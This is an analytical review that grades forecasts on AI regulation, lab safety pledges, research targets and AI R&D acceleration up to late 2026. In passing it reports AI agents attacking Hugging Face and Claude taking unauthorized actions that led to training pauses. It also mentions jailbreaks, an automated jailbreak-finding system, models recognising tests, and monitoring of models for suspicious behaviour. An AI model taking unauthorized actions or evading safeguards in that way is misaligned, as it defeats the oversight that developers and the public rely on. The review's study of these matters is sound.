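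A lenient grader could point instead to the Seoul summit of May 2024, where more than three leading labs agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't keep below set thresholds. Metaculus forecasters apparently didn't think this was enough, because about a year later they gave a similar question only a 10% chance of resolving yes. The workshop's forecast was 50%, so its score is the same whether or not the Seoul agreement counts.

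Participants, like many other forecasters, underestimated AI capabilities. They gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027, and Meta's Llama 3.1 model roughly matched it in July 2024.

Workshop participants returned several times to the idea that a "warning shot", an alarming but limited disaster, would lead governments to act. They gave US limits on computing power by 2025 a 30% chance if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10% if it didn't. They put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 80%, but the threshold was low. A disaster qualified if it drew a public statement of concern from one senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

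These figures don't quite fit together. Let c be the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2025:

chance of limits by 2025 = 30% × c + 10% × (1 − c)

If the risk was constant over time, 80% by 2030 implies that c was about 33%. The chance of limits by 2025 would then be 16.5%, which is higher than the 15% that participants gave for 2027. Small contradictions like this are likely when different handfuls of people answer different questions.

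The events of 2026 give the warning-shot theory limited support. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July brought the heads of AI companies before the Security Council, but no limits on computing power followed. The strongest US measures came a month before the attack. A reported jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) prompted the order against Anthropic, so the government was reacting to what people might do with a model.

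### Forecasts of the EU Act, a federal law and SB 1047

Prediction platforms offer more forecasts, but their pages often show only the last one before a question closed.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the AI Act before 16 June 2023 | 62% | Yes | 0.14 |
| EU officially publishes the AI Act before 25 May 2024 | 16%, final | No, published on 12 July | 0.03 |
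| California's SB 1047 becomes law in 2024 | 26%, September 2024 | No, vetoed | 0.07 |
| US creates an agency to regulate AI by the end of 2024 | 13%, November 2024 | No | 0.02 |
| Congress passes a major AI law by 10 January 2025 | 14%, November 2024 | No | 0.02 |
| US enacts a binding AI law before 2026 | 1%, final | No | 0.00 |
| US enacts an AI safety law before 2027 | 30%, May 2026 | None by early December | 0.09 |

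Final forecasts can look better than they are. *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (Schoenegger, 2021) opened in December 2021, and its final median was 30 May 2024, nine days after the real date. But the EU's timetable was public by spring 2024, so the result shows little about what forecasters knew in 2021. The 99% forecast on Metaculus' *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (2023) has the same problem, because the question stayed open until the Act was published.

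The 62% forecast was harder. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) had less than two weeks and were too cautious about a vote that took place on schedule. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) were right to expect a delay, because the official text appeared seven weeks after final approval.

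Predictions about laws can also be hard to grade when a law enters into force before its duties apply. In August 2023 Metaculus gave a 75% chance that, before 2025, laws would be "in place" requiring AI systems that imitate people to disclose that they are AI. The EU AI Act was in force by then and contained such a duty, but the duty was not due to apply until August 2026. Companies planning around the Act's original dates had a similar problem when its high-risk duties were delayed by 16 to 24 months. That delay makes the State of AI Report's 2024 prediction of softer implementation look better, though it came after the prediction's deadline.

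The boldest forecast of a federal law came from Samuel Hammond, a policy writer at a Washington think tank. In Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023), he bet $800 against $400 that Congress would pass major AI regulation by 10 January 2025. He needed a probability p of at least two-thirds to break even:

400p = 800(1 − p), so p = 2/3

In the same article, Hammond wrote that the probability "may not be high in absolute terms", which doesn't fit such a bet. He argued that Congress usually does nothing and then moves very fast in a crisis, as when it passed a $2.2 trillion relief act two weeks after the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic. He expected an event to make the power of AI clear in the same way within 12 to 18 months.

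Manifold's *Will the U.S. Congress pass, by January 10, 2025, a major bill* shows that the bet's terms were broad and that a law on AI and personal data could have counted, but no qualifying law passed. As a 67% forecast, the bet has a squared error of 0.44. Hammond's mechanism has held up better than his date, since a jump in AI's hacking ability in 2026 made the executive branch, though not Congress, act within weeks.

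In December 2024, Time's *Congress may finally take on AI in 2025. Here's what to expect* raised hopes that Congress might legislate on AI the following year, but the only result that year was the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A November 2024 list of related markets on Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency* gave a 43% chance that the US would regulate AI development by the end of 2025. By October 2025 the figure had fallen to 15%.

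The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* set a stricter test, requiring binding rules aimed at AI and excluding executive orders. The TAKE IT DOWN Act didn't qualify because it concerns the publication of content. According to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*, the real-money betting market Polymarket resolved a similar question as "no".

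California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The blogger Zvi notes that this mostly meant having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. After the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to decide whether to veto it. *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* asks why markets were so pessimistic when he vetoed only about 15% of bills. One reply was that Newsom wanted to be president and so cared about national politics and the technology industry.

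Forecasters correctly thought Governor Newsom was likely to veto SB 1047, California's AI regulation bill. On 20 September, traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 77%, and Metaculus gave the bill a 23% chance of becoming law. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, quoted in Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and could create a false sense of security.

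A year later he signed a successor, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, so anyone who had read the veto as a lasting refusal to regulate was wrong. In February 2026, the crowd in Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) gave a 72% chance that a court would block at least part of the new law by that October. It is unclear whether any court did.

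### The 2026 contest question

The blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) and Metaculus run a forecasting contest each year. One question in the 2026 contest was whether the US would enact an AI safety statute or executive order that year. Only forecasts standing on 17 January count towards the prizes, according to the blog's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*.

Under the main conditions of Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, a federal law or executive order must impose at least one new safety requirement, such as safety evaluations, incident reporting or access controls, on a private company that develops or deploys AI. The requirement must depend on a model's general capability, not on a particular use or audience.

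Three events in June 2026 came close.

| Event | Law or executive order | Binding on a company | Based on general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order on early access | Yes | No | Arguable, since the test is hacking ability |
| Commerce Department's order to Anthropic | No | Yes | Arguable, since it named two models |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | No | In practice, perhaps | Unclear |

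None meets every condition, so the likely ruling is "no" unless the government does something new before 31 December. That would be correct under the question's wording. But the US forced a company to withdraw its best models in 2026, and "access controls" are among the question's examples of a safety requirement. A reader who saw only the result would wrongly conclude that the US had imposed nothing on AI developers that year.

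Forecasts changed with the news. An early copy of the question on Manifold stood at 37% in January, but only three people had traded on it. The main market was at 26% in May. One automated trader in that market raised its estimate from 12% to 45% after White House officials said they were studying a system for vetting new models. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

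The signed order was much weaker than that. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that it even cut government access to 30 days, from 90 in a May draft that the White House had shelved. By July, 820 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance at 21%. If the answer is "no", that forecast has a squared error of 0.04.

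Polymarket's odds of a federal AI safety law fell further. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows them at 30% in mid-May, and ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* shows 9% on 3 June, the day after Trump signed the order. Only a law would count, so the order didn't resolve the question, but traders may have thought it made a law less likely.

Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) opened after the action against Anthropic. It excludes export-control orders, voluntary frameworks and executive orders that have not led to final rules. The market's probability was 35%, with few traders. One trader estimated 15 to 18%, because a federal agency normally has to publish a draft rule and invite comments first, and none had done so.

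### Pauses and international bodies

Platforms also hosted questions about a pause in training large models. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training* resolved "no" at the start of 2025. So did a question from jleibowich and Aldred (2023) about whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would pause training over a dangerous capability by the end of 2024.

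Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) concerned a safety pause on all training runs above a certain size before 2026. The forecast was 2.5% in mid-2025. A pause of any length would have counted, according to Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*.

In August 2026, more than seven months after that deadline, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to SmarterX. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training soon afterwards, but that neither company stopped development. These pauses might not have met the condition about all large runs. Still, a forecaster who gave such an event a 2.5% chance in 2025 was right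 about the deadline but might have been surprised a year later.

Forecasts of international rules vary widely. The 2023 workshop gave a 16% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring each to be open about its large training runs. In November 2024, Manifold's traders gave a 66% chance that an international AI watchdog would enter into force by May 2027. A similar Metaculus question, about an agency to oversee the most powerful AI before 2030, stood at 73%.

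In October 2025 another market, listed beside Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency*, gave a 40% chance of a global organisation responsible for AI safety and regulation by the end of 2028. This is lower than the estimates from a year earlier, despite the later deadline. The questions were worded differently, but the higher estimates look far too optimistic given the record of the summits. Manifold uses play money, and traders gain little by tying it up for years to correct the price of a long-term market. Some traders may also have expected a weak body with a grand name to count.

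### How safe it is to predict no new law

So far, "no" has been the right answer to every one of these questions about a new federal law. Most bills die in committee, and both chambers and usually the president must agree before a bill becomes law. This makes the no-change baseline hard to beat for questions about Congress that run for a year or less.

Relying on the rarity of major AI laws works much less well elsewhere. The EU AI Act had passed through most of a fixed procedure by early 2024, so a forecaster who used this approach would have missed it. In 2026, the EU passed another law to delay parts of the Act. American states enacted 219 AI bills in 2025, according to Consumer Federation of America (2025), although most were narrow or had little effect on AI companies. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

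In an older case, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance to *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?* The question resolved yes, for a squared error of 0.56. But the resolution the Parliament passed in 2017 asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for advanced robots and did not grant one. Symbolic or advisory measures pass more easily than binding ones, and question titles don't always make clear which kind is meant.

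SB 1047 shows that a forecast can have more than one relevant base rate. Few strict AI laws pass, which suggested the bill would fail, but Newsom signs most bills, which suggested it would become law. The first base rate was the better guide in 2024 but would have misled a forecaster in 2025.

Even in Congress, where a forecast of no new law is likely to be right in any one year, it is a poor guide to longer planning. Suppose the chance of a binding federal law on frontier AI is 15% a year. The chance of no such law in the four years from 2023 to 2026 would be 52% (0.85⁴), but the chance of at least one in the next five years would be 56%.

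The chance may also be rising, because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight of AI companies in the coming year (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Investigations are much easier to start than laws are to pass, so that forecast could easily come true without any change in the rules.

### Whether anyone could foresee executive action

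Presidents and agencies moved much faster than Congress. The 2023 reporting duty came within months of a forecast that gave it a 15% chance, and lasted less than 15 months. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can therefore have a different answer from one about whether it will be in place on that date.

Market reactions suggest that some of these acts were surprises, since prices would not have moved much if traders had expected them. Earlier in 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never given an American company. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that traders' estimate of the company's value at its initial public offering fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two.

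The government's methods also surprised experts. On 8 June 2026 Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits for AI models without a basis in statute. Four days later the government used existing export-control law, and Anthropic disabled the models at once. The legal argument may have been sound, but it gave readers little warning of what followed.

In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1.9% chance that the US would restrict foreign access to some generative AI APIs before 2026, according to a list beside Metaculus' *Will a member of the United States Congress introduce legislation* (2022). The US imposed such a restriction in June 2026, but the forecast was reasonable because little time remained before the deadline.

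There is also evidence that the general direction was foreseeable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its writer argued, when Trump signed the June order, that the order's voluntary programme was really compulsory licensing. Anthropic's models were withdrawn within days. The piece came out after the withdrawal, so it is a report of a successful forecast and not the forecast itself. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also took the possibility seriously. Shortly before the order, their median estimate of the chance of an official restriction on a first release by 2028 was 25%.

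Nobody seems to have predicted the combination of date, company and legal method in the order to Anthropic. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's approach as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which leaves forecasters few procedures to track. They could track the EU's delay of its high-risk rules through a bill and a public deadline, but the order came on a Friday evening.

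RAND's question excluded executive orders, Polymarket's counted only laws, and the ACX question allowed executive orders but not orders from a department. A forecaster could therefore answer all three correctly and still fail to warn a company that relied on Anthropic's models that it might lose access to them overnight.

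## What AI labs said they would do and what they expected

Because few laws are in force, much of AI safety still depends on what frontier labs choose to do. They publish forecasts of danger, research targets and pledges. Precautions may prevent a danger that a lab forecast. A lab can miss a research target because the problem was too hard or because it stopped funding the work. It can break a pledge, or avoid breaking it by rewriting it first.

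Todd found that company leaders have tended to expect new capabilities a little too early, and a smaller set of forecasts is consistent with this. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled forecasts, including three by company leaders, all of which missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk of xAI expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably also the least cautious. Amodei's forecast may have nearly come true a year late, at least inside his own company. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its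 production codebases.

### Amodei's warning about biological attacks

The forecast of danger that is easiest to date is in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could help people misuse biology. It found that models could already supply some of the difficult steps that are not in textbooks, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that, without suitable guardrails, AI would supply "all the missing pieces" in two to three years, making many more people technically capable of a large-scale attack.

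He called this a straightforward extrapolation. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model grew two- to fivefold a year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithms became twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, these trends give growth of 5.7 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years. The testimony contains no rule for converting such growth into skill at biology, so the forecast rested more on the experts' judgement than on the arithmetic.

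On 22 May 2025, slightly before the forecast period began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. These included filters for dangerous biology requests and better protection of the model's weights. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model needed these safeguards, but had not established that it did. The decision is therefore stronger evidence that Amodei took his own warning seriously than that the warning was correct.

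Later evidence is mixed. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices found no large benefit from AI, while the AI Security Institute's internal studies were more worrying. A fair grade for the forecast is "partial", because AI became much better at biology within the period, as Amodei expected, but nobody has shown that it could supply "all the missing pieces" to a person who lacked them. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because a "substantial risk" could mean a 20% chance, which is consistent with either outcome.

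The condition about guardrails also complicates the grade. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests, and had raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. No publicly known attack exploited the gap. This slightly weakens the argument that safeguards explain the absence of an attack, although Anthropic had other layers of protection and very few people attempt such attacks in any year.

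Amodei stood to gain from being believed, since his company markets itself as the careful developer. But he also asked Congress to make safety tests compulsory. He told senators that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome", which a company is unlikely to say just to win customers.

### Research targets

| Target | Announced | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
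|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | July 2027 | Open, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
| Anthropic: interpretability that reliably detects most model problems | April 2025 | 2027 | Open |
| OpenAI: an automated AI research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Probably reached in ability, but without an agreed test |
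| Anthropic: find as many jailbreaks as its bug-bounty participants | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Hit in October 2026, by its own assessment |

OpenAI announced the first target on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, which makes its work hard for people to check. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do most of the remaining research. OpenAI acknowledged that success was not guaranteed.

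The team published some results. In December 2023 it tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people might one day have to. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and measured how much of GPT-4's advantage survived:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct training answers − weak supervisor's score)

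If the supervisor scored 60%, and the strong model scored 90% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the supervisor's answers, the method would have recovered half the gap. On language tasks, the best method brought GPT-4 to roughly the level of GPT-3.5. It worked less well on the kind of preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. This was useful early research, but a long way from supervising a superintelligence.

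Both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it within days. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and the company said it would integrate the work into its other research. The target is still open because the deadline is seven months away, but the programme, which was expected to run for four years, lasted ten months.

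OpenAI had also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received this share. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% was based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total computing power had tripled every year, that amount would have been 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three. A grader would need OpenAI's internal records to determine whether it kept the promise. But OpenAI controlled its computing power, so the difficulty of alignment would not excuse a failure to provide it.

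In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. A bigger obstacle to judging this target is that nobody knows how many problems a model has, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found most of them.

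Auditors could estimate how many problems a model has by comparing two teams' findings, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from how many animals they catch twice. Suppose one team finds 40 problems, a second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. If the teams search independently, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60, so the first team has found about two-thirds. The estimate is too low if some problems are hard for everyone to find, and these may include the most dangerous ones.

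Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, does not treat this as solved. It lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some misaligned behaviour may be harder to find than the company expects. If the deadline is the start of 2027, the target will probably be only partly met at best.

Altman announced the intern target in October 2025, along with the goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said that OpenAI might "totally fail" but that the public had an interest in knowing its plans. He said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips but did not specify what work it had to do. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI-produced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is more than anyone would expect of an intern. However, mathematics is easier to check than AI research, so the solution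 is strong evidence of ability but does not prove that the system OpenAI described existed on time. The target concerns capability, but it matters for safety because the same system could speed up work on both dangerous models and safeguards.

The bug-bounty target was much easier to grade. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic committed to building an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological filters that would do at least as well as the combined efforts of hundreds of outside participants. The company pays these participants for successful attacks. It had "moderate confidence" that it would meet the target. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its findings with those from bounties held between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

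Anthropic also chose the goal and judged the result. Its published goals are meant to be "ambitious but achievable", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, so it should meet them more often than it would meet a bold research target. One of the easier goals was to launch "moonshot" security projects, which Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* counts as complete because the company had selected two projects and started work on them. The goal was only to begin, so meeting it isn't evidence that the research worked.

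### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and reporting on models' limitations. Nine more companies joined later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments, using a detailed rubric and public evidence of what each had done. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 got zero on this, so the other five averaged about 54%.

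These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A lab may protect its weights well but say little about how, because a detailed description could help a thief. The 11 companies that scored zero may therefore have had some security, but outsiders had no way to check whether they kept the promise, which gave them little reason to spend money on keeping it.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. By March 2025, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. One of the 12, xAI, had published only a draft. It missed its own May deadline for the final version and released it in August.

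Publishing a framework was the easiest commitment to meet, because a company could do so with one that left out most of what an aviation or nuclear regulator would expect. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The median company could have raised its score from 18% to 52% just by copying the others' best practices. The criteria were demanding and went beyond the Seoul text, so the scores don't measure what share of its promises a company kept.

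A lab also has to follow its framework under commercial pressure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments require transparency but set no deadline for publishing test results, so either position could be argued. Still, an official who expected the results before the public could use the model would have been disappointed.

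Anthropic publishes an account of how it meets its own commitments, including its assessments of cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A list of procedures is some evidence of effort, but it can't show whether a bad test result would stop a profitable release.

### Changing the policy before it applies

A lab's safety policy usually promises that if a model reaches a certain level of danger, the lab will have certain safeguards ready. Anthropic published the first such policy from a frontier lab in September 2023. As quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safeguards.

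Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026. One of the two changes that matter most for judging the original pledge came on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated its stronger safeguards. Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude some insiders who could already obtain access to systems that handle model weights. The change was limited, and the company may have been right that the old standard was impractical. But because of the timing, it never had to show whether it could meet the original requirement.

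The second change was much larger. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. If a lab pauses alone, the only effect may be that less careful rivals take the lead.

Anthropic (2026) also argued that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. This is a serious argument, because in 2023 nobody knew which tests would remain informative or which safeguards would matter most, and a company that refused to change its policy could waste effort on outdated requirements. The policy had always allowed revision. Version 3.0 also introduced regular risk reports, outside reviews of them and a public list of safety goals with dates, which outsiders can use to check the company's work.

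Critics reply that many readers had understood the pause as unconditional. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all labs' safety commitments worthless. Anthropic's stated reason, competition, also weakens its defenders' case, because competition was an obvious possibility in 2023 and its arrival therefore taught the company little about AI safety. If the pledge depended on rivals making similar ones, Anthropic could have said so plainly in the first version.

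OpenAI's revised framework, published in April 2025, allows it to relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm. Stating the condition is more honest than making an unconditional promise that the company doesn't expect to keep, but such conditions also mean that one careless competitor could weaken the rules at several labs.

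A grader can record the original pledge as withdrawn rather than kept or broken, but for a government that had planned around a pause, withdrawal has nearly the same effect as a breach. It is reasonable to expect more withdrawals. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that labs will change a threshold when a model that seems harmless crosses it. Such a change may be justified if the threshold was too low, but repeated changes would leave no threshold that a lab had to respect.

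### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If each model helps build a better one sooner, safety work and regulation may not keep up. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, writes that the company will consider the threshold met when it "observe[s] or expect[s]" one year of progress that equals two years at the normal pace. The normal pace has two benchmarks: the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and the progress Anthropic would now expect without AI's help. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

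The two tests can produce different results. In a hypothetical example, models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and would now gain 12 without AI's help, because the company has more chips and staff. A gain of 20 points would be double the old pace but only 1.67 times the pace without AI's help. Models would have to gain 24 points to meet both tests.

Anthropic's early evidence on the risks from automated R&D was thin. Its February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to about 17% of staff could still have disagreed, at the usual confidence level. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it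 could fully replace researchers.

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. The private estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the real figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

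The public sentence was consistent with 1.97, but nobody could measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But it said that Anthropic could plausibly have crossed its threshold by then, and that the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "not crossed" for July, so the fault was mainly in how Anthropic presented its uncertainty.

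On the same day METR published a broader investigation, for which its staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summarised the finding as AI development at twice the speed of a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

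METR's 80% figure also leaves room for disagreement about the threshold. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. The actual pace would have been 1.67 times the pace without AI, which passes the first test but not the second.

Outsiders can't settle the question because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed this material because publishing it could speed up other developers. That is a good safety reason to withhold technical details, but it is less clear why it would justify leaving the company's own doubts out of the August report.

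Anthropic then changed its position quickly. In its stock market filing of 26 October, it had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the future models it expected rather than by what it had observed from current ones. In a document from the day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one was about a single model and the other about where the research was heading.

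It makes sense to count expectations, because benchmark results show how fast research was going when a model was in development, and a company that waited for clear proof would act months late. But counting them also makes the decision a forecast. Anthropic did not reveal which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so nobody outside the company can check later whether the forecast was well calibrated.

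Some observers got there first. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published four days before the filing, Ajeya Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not taken part in the investigation or seen the removed evidence. She also worked out how much faster researchers themselves must be working. If better algorithms normally provide a share s of progress and the growth in computing power doesn't change, then doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of:

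m = 1 + 1/s

The value of m is 2.5 if s is two-thirds and 3 if s is a half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, the required increase in labour is the square of m, or between four- and ninefold. She raises this to about tenfold because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic staff informally reported a twelvefold gain, but METR had warned in its review of the February report that such self-reports are hard to calibrate, so the staff's figure is only weak support for her estimate.

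Others had expected much less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. On this question, even the company's cautious public forecast was closer than those of some of its best-informed critics, who did not have its data.

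Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to pursue its relevant safety goals, but did not oblige it to stop. One goal is a state Zinner calls "eyes on everything", in which the company records all critical development work and uses AI to search for suspicious behaviour by people and models. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. According to Brinsa, Amodei had publicly called in September for the industry to slow down. On 2 December, Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version as current, so the company had not yet changed its rules in response to its own finding.

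## Scenarios and commentators who graded themselves

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is also evidence about *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario for the future of AI. In it, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. During 2027 its systems go from automating all programming to surpassing people at nearly everything. In one ending developers slow down, and in the other they race on. The writers state that their goal is "predictive accuracy", although they could depict only one of many possible futures.

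The events in a scenario have no probabilities attached, so a grader can't calculate a Brier score. Grading the story as a whole doesn't make sense either. If it contained twenty independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, all twenty would come true only about 1% of the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead writer of AI 2027, acknowledged to Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. Graders therefore split a scenario into separate claims. They check whether the events happened and, for claims with numbers, compare actual progress with the predicted pace.

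### How fast reality followed AI 2027

In its simplest form, the measure of speed is:

pace = time the scenario allowed for some progress ÷ time it really took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario has the leading company reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. OpenAI took six months to grow as much as the scenario predicted in two, about a third of the predicted pace.

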